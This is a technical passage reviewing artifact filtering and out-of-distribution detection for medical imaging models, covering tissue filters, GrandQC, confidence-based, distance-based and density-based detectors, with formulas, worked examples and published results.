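Most quality-control programs first separate tissue from bare glass, and this step can hide the very artifacts they are meant to find. The published description of the diffusion detector doesn't mention such a filter, but without one, false alarms on the glass swamp the results. Moutselos and Maglogiannis therefore added their own. It keeps a pixel if

$$S > \tau_S \quad \text{or} \quad V < \tau_V$$

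where $S$ is the pixel's saturation (the strength of its colour), $V$ is its brightness, and $\tau_S$ and $\tau_V$ are thresholds that the software sets for each slide. Stained tissue is usually colourful and fairly dark, while glass is pale and bright.

The filter removed 41.4% of the out-of-focus annotation but only 2.6% of the air-bubble annotation. Blur mixes the tissue's colour with light from the pale gaps around it, which makes the tissue paler and brighter. Heavily blurred tissue therefore fails both of the filter's conditions, although meeting either one would have been enough to keep it. A filter based on texture would probably do worse, since blur removes fine texture. Adjusting the thresholds can't solve the problem, because these filters rely on the properties that blur destroys to identify tissue.

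The filter discarded more of the blurred tissue when the blur was more severe. On one slide, it kept 49.0% of the blurred area and 88.5% of the folded area. On two others, where the blurred tissue had not lost its colour, it kept about 88% of the blurred area. A few badly blurred slides account for most of the 41.4%, so the figure could be quite different in another collection.

The filter also improved the reported results. The detector found 89.2% of the out-of-focus pixels that remained after filtering, but only 52.7% of all those the annotators had marked. In a clinic, if a filter treats blurred tissue as glass, neither the artifact detector nor the diagnostic model processes it, and a tumour there could go unreported without any warning. Moutselos and Maglogiannis suggest using a network trained to recognise blurred tissue as tissue, but they haven't tested whether such a network would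 keep it.

### One day of biopsies

Borrecho and colleagues tested GrandQC on a routine workload by running the unmodified program overnight on all 544 biopsy slides from a randomly chosen day in 2025. They used a script to add up the area of each artifact type. The pathologists had already received the slides, so the study tests whether the program can handle the volume but not whether it changes any diagnosis.

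GrandQC took 8 hours and 39 minutes on one laptop, longer than the 7 hours and 10 minutes of scanning. It marked at least one artifact pixel on 97.1% of slides, but the median affected area was 1.46% of the tissue. Artifacts covered more than 10% of the tissue on 67 slides (12.3%), which the researchers classed as severe. Only one slide that day needed a new scan, after the scanner had joined parts of the image incorrectly.

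The 10% limit came mainly from a statistical rule for outliers, applied to the same 544 slides. It identifies slides that are unusual for this laboratory, which may not be the ones that would mislead a model. The researchers couldn't check this because the laboratory had no diagnostic models in routine use. They also had no independent annotation of the artifacts, so the number that GrandQC missed is unknown.

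Pen marks did allow a direct check, because pathologists had not yet handled the slides and none of them had any. GrandQC still reported pen on 454 of the 544 slides (83.5%), so a laboratory that rejected every slide with detected pen would have rejected most of them for a fault they didn't have. Most of these false detections were tiny, and they covered at least 1% of the tissue on only 58 slides. Some were on tissue burnt during surgery or on ink that marked the edge of the specimen.

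### Drop the tile, repair the slide or refuse the case

The simplest response to an artifact is to drop the affected tiles and analyse the rest. Weng and colleagues tested this on regions of benign tissue where artifacts had caused cancer models to falsely detect tumour in 7 of 33 bowel regions and 18 of 105 lung regions. Masking the artifacts with GrandQC removed all 25 errors. However, masking can also hide a real tumour, because the tissue under the artifact is no longer analysed.

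Parreño Centeno and colleagues measured how excluding mostly-background tiles affects cancer detection on whole slides. They trained models on 4,000 tiles from each of 244 lymph-node slides, 110 of which contained cancer that had spread from the breast. The AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.758 with randomly chosen tiles and 0.839 when they excluded tiles that were more than half background.

This gain came from removing background, much of it bare glass. Random selection fills many of the 4,000 places with tiles that contain no tissue, and only 1.1% of the tiles it chose from the cancer slides showed tumour. A rule that limited both background and artifacts raised that share to 5.6%. Limiting artifacts alone brought no clear benefit, and the strictest limit lowered the AUROC by 0.047. The random baseline was also weak. The tissue-finding software normally used with this type of model gave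 an average AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.847 for the best rule that combined both limits, although the two methods chose from different pools of tiles.

The distinction between background and artifact is also unclear. The network classified many scanner marks on bare glass as background, so the background rule removed some artifacts too. On one cancer slide, tiles that were mostly background made up 19.5% of the input but received 94.9% of the model's weighting. Removing them lowered the predicted probability of cancer from 0.959 to 0.153, which turned a correct result into a missed cancer. The model had apparently based its correct result on the wrong evidence.

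In a separate experiment on lung cancer, Parreño Centeno and colleagues varied the limit on artifacts in training tiles. Excluding every tile with any predicted artifact reduced the pool by about 43%, from 45,211 tiles to 25,748. They then trained all the models on equal numbers of tiles.

| Artifact allowed in a training tile | Tiles available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25,748 | 87.4% |
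| up to 1% | 31,880 | 89.2% |
| up to 5% | 35,276 | 89.2% |
| any amount | 45,211 | 88.0% |

These differences are small, and the test tiles came from only ten patients. Using equal numbers also removed the main advantage of the looser limits, leaving more data for training. Since all the test tiles were free of predicted artifacts, the experiment can't show which model would do best on a folded or blurred slide.

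Strict limits also discard tissue that a pathologist could use. In a test by Parreño Centeno and colleagues, a pathologist rated 43 of 100 tiles usable, 45 unusable and 12 uncertain. A rule that allowed at most 1% artifact and required at least 50% tissue rejected 40 of the 45 unusable tiles, but also 18 of the 43 usable ones. Developers can instead train a model to tolerate artifacts. When the researchers pasted real artifacts into the training tiles of a model that outlines tumours, its Dice score on badly damaged tiles rose from 0.836 to 0.896 and did not fall on undamaged ones.

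Rescanning helps only if the fault arose in the scanner. A bubble will still be there in the next scan, so someone has to replace the coverslip, and a fold may require a new slice from the wax block. SlideInspect, another quality-control system, accordingly recommends either no action, a new scan, a new coverslip or a new slice. The type of artifact doesn't always determine which is needed. As Borrecho and colleagues explain, dark spots can come from dirt in the scanner, on the coverslip or on the tissue, so a person has to inspect each flagged slide.

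Refusing the case and leaving the diagnosis to a pathologist makes most sense for small biopsies, where a few damaged tiles may be a large part of the tissue and there may be none left for another section. The decision can also depend on the model's answer. As with a partly dark retinal photograph, a positive finding can stand, but a negative one covers only the part that the model could analyse. A laboratory could therefore accept positive answers from damaged slides and refer the negative ones to a pathologist. Weng and colleagues similarly suggest prompting a pathologist to look again when GrandQC masks a large area. None of these studies tested such a rule, but with the Portuguese laboratory's limit of 10%, it would have applied to at most 67 of the day's 544 slides.

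## Detecting unfamiliar images from the model's own confidence

Most of the checks so far test for a particular fault, such as a knee film, head movement or a pen mark. Researchers also want general detectors that catch any unfamiliar image. The ones that need the least extra computation use numbers the diagnostic model has already produced. They assume that the model's confidence is lower on images unlike its training data. This is often true on average, but a model can also have very high confidence in its answer on an image it should never have received.

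### Scores from a single model

The simplest score, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, is the negative of the top softmax probability, $p_{\max}(x) = \max_i p_i$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, calls this a useful baseline but not a sufficient safety mechanism.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

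A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. Logits of 12, 10 and 9 give 84%, 11% and 4% at $T = 1$, but 63%, 23% and 14% at $T = 2$. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits the labels of a validation set, which brings the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy without changing any answer (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026, *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*). If the validation images are all in-distribution, the fit doesn't show how reliable the model's confidence is on other images.

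ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues proposed, adds a small change to the image itself:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the direction to adjust each pixel to make the model more confident in its current answer, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the adjustment. The software then runs the model on the adjusted image $\tilde{x}$ and takes the top probability at a chosen temperature. The method assumes that the adjustment raises confidence more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones.

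The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. In the form given by *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025), it is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

Lower energy is supposed to mean a more familiar image. At $T = 1$, logits of 12, 10 and 9 have an energy of −12.17, while logits of 2, 0 and −1 have an energy of −2.17, although both sets give the same probabilities. At this temperature, energy is related to the top probability $p_{\max}$ by $E(x) = \log p_{\max}(x) - z_{\max}$, where $z_{\max}$ is the top logit. When the model is nearly certain, $\log p_{\max}$ is close to zero, so the energy is almost exactly $-z_{\max}$.

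For segmentation, the software has to combine scores from many points into one. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) averages the scores over the points that the model labels as tumour. This formula can't flag a scan on which the model finds none of the tumour and labels no points, because there are no scores to average.

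### A knee that seems more familiar than a chest

Suppose a chest model with three labels receives a normal chest film and a knee film, and produces these invented logits:

| Film | Logits | Top probability | Energy at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chest | 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | −5.02 |
| Knee | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | −8.00 |

The knee looks more familiar than the chest film on both scores, so any threshold that accepts the chest film also accepts the knee. Changing the softmax temperature doesn't help. The knee's top logit leads the other two by 6 and 7, while the chest film's top logit leads by only 4 and 5, so the knee has the higher top probability at every temperature.

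The network's last layer computes each logit as $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ is the list of features and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are weights learned in training. Training places no direct limit on the logits of images outside the training set, so a knee could get such logits. If the bright edges of a knee joint activated the same features as a chest abnormality, only more strongly, the logits would be further apart than for any chest film. If every $b_i$ is zero, doubling every feature doubles the gaps between the logits.

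This can continue without limit. Many networks pass their numbers through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of a finite number of regions in which each logit is a linear function of the pixels. If one starts at a training image and moves a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction, one eventually enters a last region and stays there. From then on,

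$$z_i = a_i \alpha + c_i$$

where $a_i$ and $c_i$ are constants. If one label has the largest slope $a_i$, its lead keeps growing and its probability approaches 1. If that slope is positive, the energy also falls without limit, so the energy score fails too.

Real films have a limited range of pixel values, so a knee film can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. The argument shows that confidence in such a network need not fall with distance, but not that every unfamiliar image gets high confidence. Many produce weak features and small logits, and the energy score is useful for detecting those.

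Developers can also train the model to give the energies they want. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease photographs, adds this penalty during fine-tuning:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}$ are averages over in-distribution and OOD training images. The penalty pushes the energy of in-distribution images below $m_{\text{in}}$ and the energy of OOD images above $m_{\text{out}}$. It would correct the knee example if the OOD training images included knees or similar images. As with Wollek and colleagues' voting method, the result depends on which OOD images the developers collect.

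### Ambiguous images and missing training data

A model can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself. For example, a faint shadow at the base of a lung may be early pneumonia or nothing, and even an expert with a million similar films couldn't tell which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example because the training data contained no films of a certain disease. More training data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. Hong and colleagues argue that measuring uncertainty and detecting OOD images are different tasks, since an in-distribution image can also produce high uncertainty.

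A single softmax output doesn't separate the two. A deep ensemble tries to do so by comparing several models. Developers train the same architecture several times on the same data, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of images. The models should agree where the training data determine the answer, while elsewhere they are free to differ. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. For $M$ models with outputs $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and average output $\bar{p}$,

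$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, called mutual information, measures how much the models disagree. An invented example with two models and two labels shows how this works:

| Film | Probability of pneumonia from each model | Total | Average of the models | Disagreement |
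|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Unlisted disease | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Knee | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The total is the same for the first two films, so only the disagreement between the models distinguishes them. The knee film goes undetected because both models make the same mistake. This may happen often, since the models have the same architecture and training data.

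Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper way to get several opinions. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off when the model goes into use. With Monte Carlo dropout it stays on. The software runs the same image through the network $R$ times and computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the outputs:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} p^{(r)} \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(p^{(r)} - \mu\right)^2$$

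Estimating uncertainty with dropout needs only one trained model, but the amount of variation depends on a dropout rate that the developers chose. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that dropout tends to give similar uncertainty for all inputs, including those far from the training data. They also report that methods that learn a range for each weight, instead of a single value, often become overconfident on OOD images.

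Some supposed ensembles don't fit the definition either. nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program, by default trains five models for cross-validation, each on a different four-fifths of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) lists several studies that treat disagreement between these models as epistemic uncertainty. But the models are trained on different sets of patients, so some of their disagreement reflects how the data were split. By contrast, *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) includes an ensemble of five small networks that differ only in their random seeds and all use features from the same large pretrained model. If that model produces features for an unfamiliar slide that resemble those of a familiar one, all five networks receive the same misleading input.

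### From photographs to chest X-rays

In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) tested whether detectors that work on everyday photographs also work on medical images. They first trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with pictures of house numbers as the OOD images. They then ran two tests on chest X-rays from CheXpert. In the first, the model distinguished an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and X-rays with fractures were OOD. In the second, it distinguished lung opacity from pleural effusion, and X-rays with fractures or pneumonia were OOD. The table shows the AUROCs.

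| Detector | Photographs | First X-ray test | Second X-ray test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |

The Mahalanobis distance performed best on photographs but worse than the top probability in the first X-ray test. Berger and colleagues found that the features of the OOD films overlapped with those of the known diseases, whereas the house numbers formed a separate cluster. Dropout performed slightly better than the top probability in both X-ray tests, at 0.696 and 0.519.

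An AUROC of 0.458 means the model was, if anything, more confident on the OOD films. The choice of labels may partly explain this. Pneumonia usually appears on a film as an opacity, so a model that confidently answers "lung opacity" for a patient with pneumonia isn't making much of a mistake, but its confidence still counts as a failure to detect an OOD image.

ODIN did well throughout, and nearly all its advantage came from the change to the pixels. Temperature scaling alone left the AUROC at 0.678 in the first X-ray test and 0.444 in the second. With only two labels, the top probability depends only on the gap between two logits, so changing the temperature can't change the ranking except through rounding. Temperature did help in setting a threshold, because almost every film had a confidence near 100% after the pixel change, and a temperature of 5 spread the values out again. A temperature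 of 1,000, which suited the photographs, made the X-ray model underconfident.

These results are five years old, and both X-ray tests used the same collection, so they are weak evidence for choosing ODIN today. The warning about photographs has held up better, since Gutbrod and colleagues reached the same conclusion with 24 detectors. Detector rankings are also unstable within medical imaging. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) reports AUROCs on tissue images similar to those on photographs, but the ranking of detectors changed with the dataset, architecture and pretraining.

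### Ensembles and dropout in pathology

Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained models to distinguish normal lymph nodes from nodes to which breast cancer had spread. They then tested whether the models' uncertainty could reveal lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was absent from the training data. Their own method, M-heads, gives one network ten output branches, which specialise during training, so that a single run produces ten opinions. In their conference slides, Linmans and colleagues give these results, with uncertainty intervals in brackets:

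| Method | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.842 (0.775–0.913) | 45.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.883 (0.815–0.941) | 48.3% |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.868 (0.799–0.929) | 43.4% |
| M-heads | 0.917 (0.863–0.965) | 28.9% |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Dropout had a better AUROC but a slightly worse FPR than the single model, so a clinic might have gained nothing from running the network many times.

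Oh and colleagues ran a larger comparison on breast and bowel tissue, leaving some tissue types out of training and treating them as OOD. They made 20 comparisons using two architectures and several kinds of pretraining. The total entropy of a four-model ensemble beat the top probability of a single model in at least 19, by 1 to 6.5 percentage points of AUROC. It beat the ensemble's disagreement in 13 of the 20. In one bowel test, the AUROC was 0.875 for total entropy, 0.847 for the single model's top probability and 0.763 for disagreement.

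Oh and colleagues call this a contradiction, because unfamiliarity should appear in the epistemic part. One possible explanation is that a new tissue type often resembles two known ones, so every model splits its probability between the same two labels and the formula counts the result as ambiguity.

The size of the epistemic part also depends heavily on the method. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025), average total entropy was 0.009 with dropout and 0.021 with an ensemble. The epistemic part, measured as disagreement between predictions, made up about 22% of the total for dropout and 62% for the ensemble. A hospital therefore can't treat either percentage as the share of uncertainty that more data would remove. Average entropy and disagreement were both higher on OOD scans, where the outlines were also less accurate, but these averages don't show how many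 OOD scans a threshold would catch.

*Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that uncertainty was mostly aleatoric in an ensemble trained on chest X-rays from one institution. It leaves testing on X-rays from other hospitals to future work, so it can't show whether the ensemble's models would disagree more on those images.

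### The case for confidence scores

The top probability takes no extra computation and is available even when a hospital can't inspect the inner layers of a model it bought. Many other detectors need the features or the training images, which may be confidential. An ensemble of ten models takes about ten times as much computation as one model, but averaging their answers usually improves the diagnosis as well.

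Confidence scores also stay the same when a change in the images doesn't affect the model's output. If a new scanner leaves the logits as they were, the clinic doesn't refer good scans needlessly. Berger and colleagues consider this the main theoretical advantage over a separate detector. It becomes a disadvantage when the model misses something that matters, because a tumour that barely changes the logits also barely changes the score.

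Many of the images these scores catch are ambiguous, and clinics have good reason to want those flagged. A film with a 52% chance of pneumonia deserves a second look whether or not it is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-aware deep-learning model for prediction of supratentorial hematoma expansion* ran its network 100 times on each head CT with dropout on, to pick out confident predictions of whether a brain haemorrhage would grow. The extra runs may not always be worthwhile. In lymph-node pathology, *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* found that uncertainty measures added little to the plain softmax probability for predicting errors, and that dropout was the least suitable of them.

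## Detecting unfamiliar images by distance and density

A classifier's logits keep only a small part of the information in its features, the part that helps it choose between its labels. A chest model might give a knee film and a chest film the same logits even though their features differ in hundreds of dimensions. Another family of general detectors therefore checks whether an image's features resemble those of the training images, and makes little use of the model's prediction.

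### From an image to a distance

Each layer of an image network produces a stack of grids, and each grid records where one pattern appears in the image and how strongly. Averaging each grid gives one number per pattern. The CT network in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* has five stages, which give 48, 96, 192, 384 and 768 of these numbers, so a block of a scan becomes a list of 1,488 numbers. This list is a point in a 1,488-dimensional space, where the training images form a cloud of points.

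The ordinary distance from the centre of the cloud would be a crude detector score, because it treats every feature alike. Some features vary widely among normal images, so a large value means little. Others hardly vary, so even a small deviation is suspicious. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the new image's list of features, and $\mu$ lists each feature's average over the training images. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. Developers compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ once from the training images.

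Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with means of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance is 1 for the first point, since $D^2 = 2^2/4 = 1$, and 4 for the second, since $D^2 = 2^2/0.25 = 16$. The distances differ because 2 is one standard deviation of the first feature but four of the second.

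For classifiers, developers usually compute a separate mean for each label and use the distance to the closest mean. To compute this distance, a hospital needs only the means and $\Sigma$, not the training images.

### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance treats the cloud of training images as a single ellipsoid, or one ellipsoid per label. This can be badly misleading if the training images form separate groups. Suppose half come from a scanner that puts some feature near −5 and half from a scanner that puts it near 5. The mean is 0, so a new image with a value of 0 gets the lowest possible distance, although no training image is near it.

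The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the cloud's shape. It is the distance from the new image's features to those of the $k$-th closest training image, $z_k$:

$$s(x) = \lVert h(x) - h(z_k) \rVert_2$$

In the example, the image at 0 scores about 5, while an image close to either group scores near zero. With $k$ above 1, a single odd training image can't make a foreign image look familiar. But if $k$ exceeds half the number of training images, an image at 5 has its $k$-th neighbour in the other group and scores about 10, so the image at 0 again looks more familiar than the training images.

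Wherever the software runs, it has to store the features of every training image. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists this as a privacy concern.

### The residual and ViM

Training images usually vary a lot in some directions of the feature space and very little in the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation. If the columns of a matrix $P$ are those directions, and $h$ is measured from a fixed origin, the residual is the length of whatever they leave unexplained:

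$$r(x) = \lVert h - P P^{\top} h \rVert$$

In the two-feature example, the first feature is the main direction. The point (2, 0) has a residual of 0, and (0, 2) has a residual of 2.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the logits, as Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*. It multiplies the residual by a constant $\alpha$ and treats the result as the logit of an extra label, in effect the "none of these" that the softmax lacks. The score is that label's probability:

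$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_{i} e^{z_i}}$$

Developers choose $\alpha$ so that the extra logit and the top logit have the same average over the training images.

ViM can catch the knee film that looked more familiar than a chest film on both confidence scores, but only if the knee's residual is large enough. The chest film had logits of 5, 1 and 0, and the knee had 8, 2 and 1. If the chest film's extra logit is 5, its ViM score is 0.49. If the knee's residual is twice as large, its extra logit is 10 and its score is 0.88. If the knee's residual is only 40% larger, its extra logit is 7 and its score is 0.27, so the knee again looks more familiar than the chest because the model's very confident wrong answer outweighs the larger residual.

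### When there are more features than scans

Applying the Mahalanobis distance to unreduced features can take a lot of time and storage. The liver study, *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether the distance could detect scans on which a model's outline of the liver fell below the study's Dice threshold. With unreduced features, the inverse of $\Sigma$ for the first model took about 2.6 hours to compute and 75.5 GB to store. At eight bytes per entry, that implies nearly 100,000 features per scan.

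The training set had only 337 scans, which can vary in at most 336 directions. In every other direction, the variance in $\Sigma$ is almost zero, and dividing by it turns even a tiny deviation into a huge distance. The average distance was 1,203 for training scans, 1.47 billion for new scans that the model outlined well, and 1.52 billion for new scans that it didn't. Distance separated these two groups of new scans no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48.

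Using PCA to reduce the features to 256 numbers raised the AUROC to 0.93 and cut the computing time to about three seconds. At a threshold that caught 90% of the failures, the detector flagged 3 of the 13 acceptable scans. The table gives the AUROCs for all four models, with the best setting for each method. Swin UNETR is a segmentation network whose encoder is a transformer, unlike nnU-Net's. "Pooled" means the researchers averaged neighbouring values in the feature grids.

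| Model | Failed scans | Mahalanobis, all features | Mahalanobis, PCA | Neighbours, all features | Neighbours, pooled | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, Swin UNETR | 14 of 27 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| MRI, Swin UNETR, larger training set | 7 of 352 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| MRI, nnU-Net | 349 of 352 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CT, nnU-Net | 22 of 248 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

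Reducing the dimensions clearly helps the Mahalanobis distance, but the exact figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the number of components and the value of $k$ that gave the best AUROC on the test scans. The nnU-Net result for MRI, highlighted in the paper's conclusion, compares 349 failures with only three acceptable scans. For CT, PCA barely helped. UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, did better with an AUROC of 0.68, but the top probability had a higher AUROC.

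Nearest neighbours may have done well on MRI because the method avoids inverting $\Sigma$. This explanation is simpler than the idea that they handle separate groups better, which is doubtful. With pooled features, the best $k$ for all three MRI models was 256, and the training sets had only 337 or 371 scans, so the score measured the distance to most of the training set rather than to a neighbourhood.

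The residual uses only the directions that PCA discards, which are those in which training images hardly vary. If PCA keeps just the first feature of the two-feature example, (0, 2) becomes 0 and looks normal. Discarding these directions makes sense when they contain mostly noise, as they seem to with 100,000 features and 337 scans. It is a mistake if a foreign image differs from the training images mainly in those directions.

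Even a good distance score may not show whether the outline is right. Six scans from one patient, whose large tumour had left parts of the liver missing, had noticeably higher distances than the rest, but their Dice scores varied widely.

### Choosing the layer

Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger structures that help separate the labels. A late layer may therefore barely respond to a pacemaker if the model's task never required detecting one, while an early layer may respond to the pacemaker but also to harmless changes in contrast.

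The evidence on which layer to use is mixed. In the lung-tumour study, features from any single stage detected abdominal scans with an AUROC above 0.98. For chest scans without cancer, the early stages were the best individual stages, with AUROCs of about 0.88 to 0.90, but combining all stages worked better. Lotfi and colleagues also got their best overall results from all stages together, but the last two stages worked best for brain scans showing other diseases or from other populations. A developer would have to test the layers on the kinds of image the hospital expects, and a layer that suits those may miss other kinds.

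### Density and normalizing flows

A density model estimates how tightly the training images are packed around each point. The Mahalanobis distance amounts to a simple density model. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the log of their density is $-\tfrac{1}{2}D(h)^2$ plus a constant, so a larger distance means a lower density.

A normalizing flow can fit more complicated shapes. It passes the features through a series of reversible steps until the training points look like draws from a standard Gaussian. In a common kind of step, a coupling layer, the flow splits the $n$ features into two parts:

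$$y_{1:m} = h_{1:m} \qquad y_{m+1:n} = h_{m+1:n} \odot e^{s(h_{1:m})} + t(h_{1:m})$$

The first $m$ features pass through unchanged. Two small networks, $s$ and $t$, use them to compute how much to scale and shift each remaining feature ($\odot$ means multiplying matching entries). Because the first $m$ features haven't changed, the software can recompute the same scaling and shifts and undo the step exactly. Later layers change the features that earlier layers left alone.

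If $z$ is the final output, the log-likelihood of the original features is

$$\log p(h) = \log p_Z(z) + \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{j} s_j$$

where $p_Z$ is the standard Gaussian density and $s_j$ are the outputs of $s$. The second term corrects for stretching, because points that the flow had to pull apart must have been packed more tightly before. Training adjusts the networks to make this likelihood as high as possible for the training images. The negative of the log-likelihood then serves as a detector score.

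### Why a foreign image can be "likely"

A flow can also work directly on pixels, but its likelihoods are then unreliable for detecting unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) tested GLOW, a well-known flow, on six medical image collections. When the foreign images came from other collections, GLOW's average AUROC was 0.354, which means it tended to assign higher likelihoods to foreign images than to familiar ones. With COVID-19 chest X-rays as the familiar images, the AUROC was 0.09.

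A point can have high density even though images are rarely found near it. A standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, $e^{500}$ times that at a typical point. Yet random draws almost never land near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume, and nearly all of them lie between 29 and 34 units away. An image at the centre would have a higher likelihood than all the training images and still be nothing like them.

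Similarly, with real images, a flow trained on detailed tissue may give a smooth, plain picture a very high likelihood because its pixels are easy to predict. Lotfi and colleagues warn that pixel-based density models often capture low-level statistics instead of meaningful content.

One remedy is to test for typicality, which means rejecting images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. Another way to test for it is to check whether the length of the log-likelihood's gradient is normal for training images. In the Gaussian example, this length equals the distance from the centre, so it is 0 at the peak and about 32 at a typical point. In tests by Abdi and colleagues, a flow-based typicality score that uses this gradient had an average AUROC of 0.862 on images from other collections, but its AUROC for the COVID-19 collection was still only 0.573.

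### Scores from diffusion trajectories

Abdi and colleagues' own detector also uses this gradient, but estimates it with a diffusion model, whose estimate of the noise in an image is proportional to the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images. The software adds noise to a new image in five steps along a fixed path and records the estimate $\epsilon_t$ at each one. It never has to reconstruct the image. The score combines the estimates with their rate of change $\dot{\epsilon}_t$, which reflects how the path curves:

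$$s(x) = \Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{5} \epsilon_t \Big\rVert^{3} + \Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{5} \dot{\epsilon}_t \Big\rVert^{3}$$

The last step fits a smooth curve to the scores of known familiar images and flags a new image if its score is improbable under that curve.

A diffusion model trained once can detect OOD images for several tasks. In a test on blood-cell images, with some classes treated as OOD, a model trained on about 90,000 images of bowel tissue had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.886 for one trained on the familiar blood cells. Training on everyday photographs gave 0.597, and combining all the colour medical collections gave 0.775. The choice of training collection matters, but choosing one with this method requires some OOD images to test on.

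Averaged over the six collections, the reusable version had an AUROC of 0.833 for unseen classes and 0.937 for images from other collections. A hospital would need the diffusion model and a set of its own familiar images to fit the curve, but no disease labels. Scoring took 55 milliseconds per image on an H100, an expensive data-centre graphics processor, compared with 940 milliseconds for a method that reconstructs the image. The images were only 128 by 128 pixels, so full-size films would probably take longer to score, or lose detail if shrunk.

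### A flow added to a finished model

Lotfi and colleagues fit a normalizing flow to the features of an existing classifier rather than to pixels, and keep the classifier's weights fixed. They average the feature grids from each of the classifier's five stages, join the results into one vector and scale it to unit length. The flow has four coupling layers and learns the density of these vectors across the training images.

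Their harder test used a model that grades brain tumours on T1-weighted MRI. It had 155 familiar scans, of which 80 came from a Swiss hospital that had contributed no training scans. A detector that rejected scans just for coming from a new hospital would therefore have done badly. The 21 kinds of OOD scan fell into five groups:

| Change | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other organ (abdomen, lower spine) | 1.000 |
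| Other modality or MRI sequence | 0.944 |
| Simulated faults | 0.910 |
| Other population (children, patients in sub-Saharan Africa) | 0.703 |
| Other diagnosis, or a healthy brain | 0.684 |

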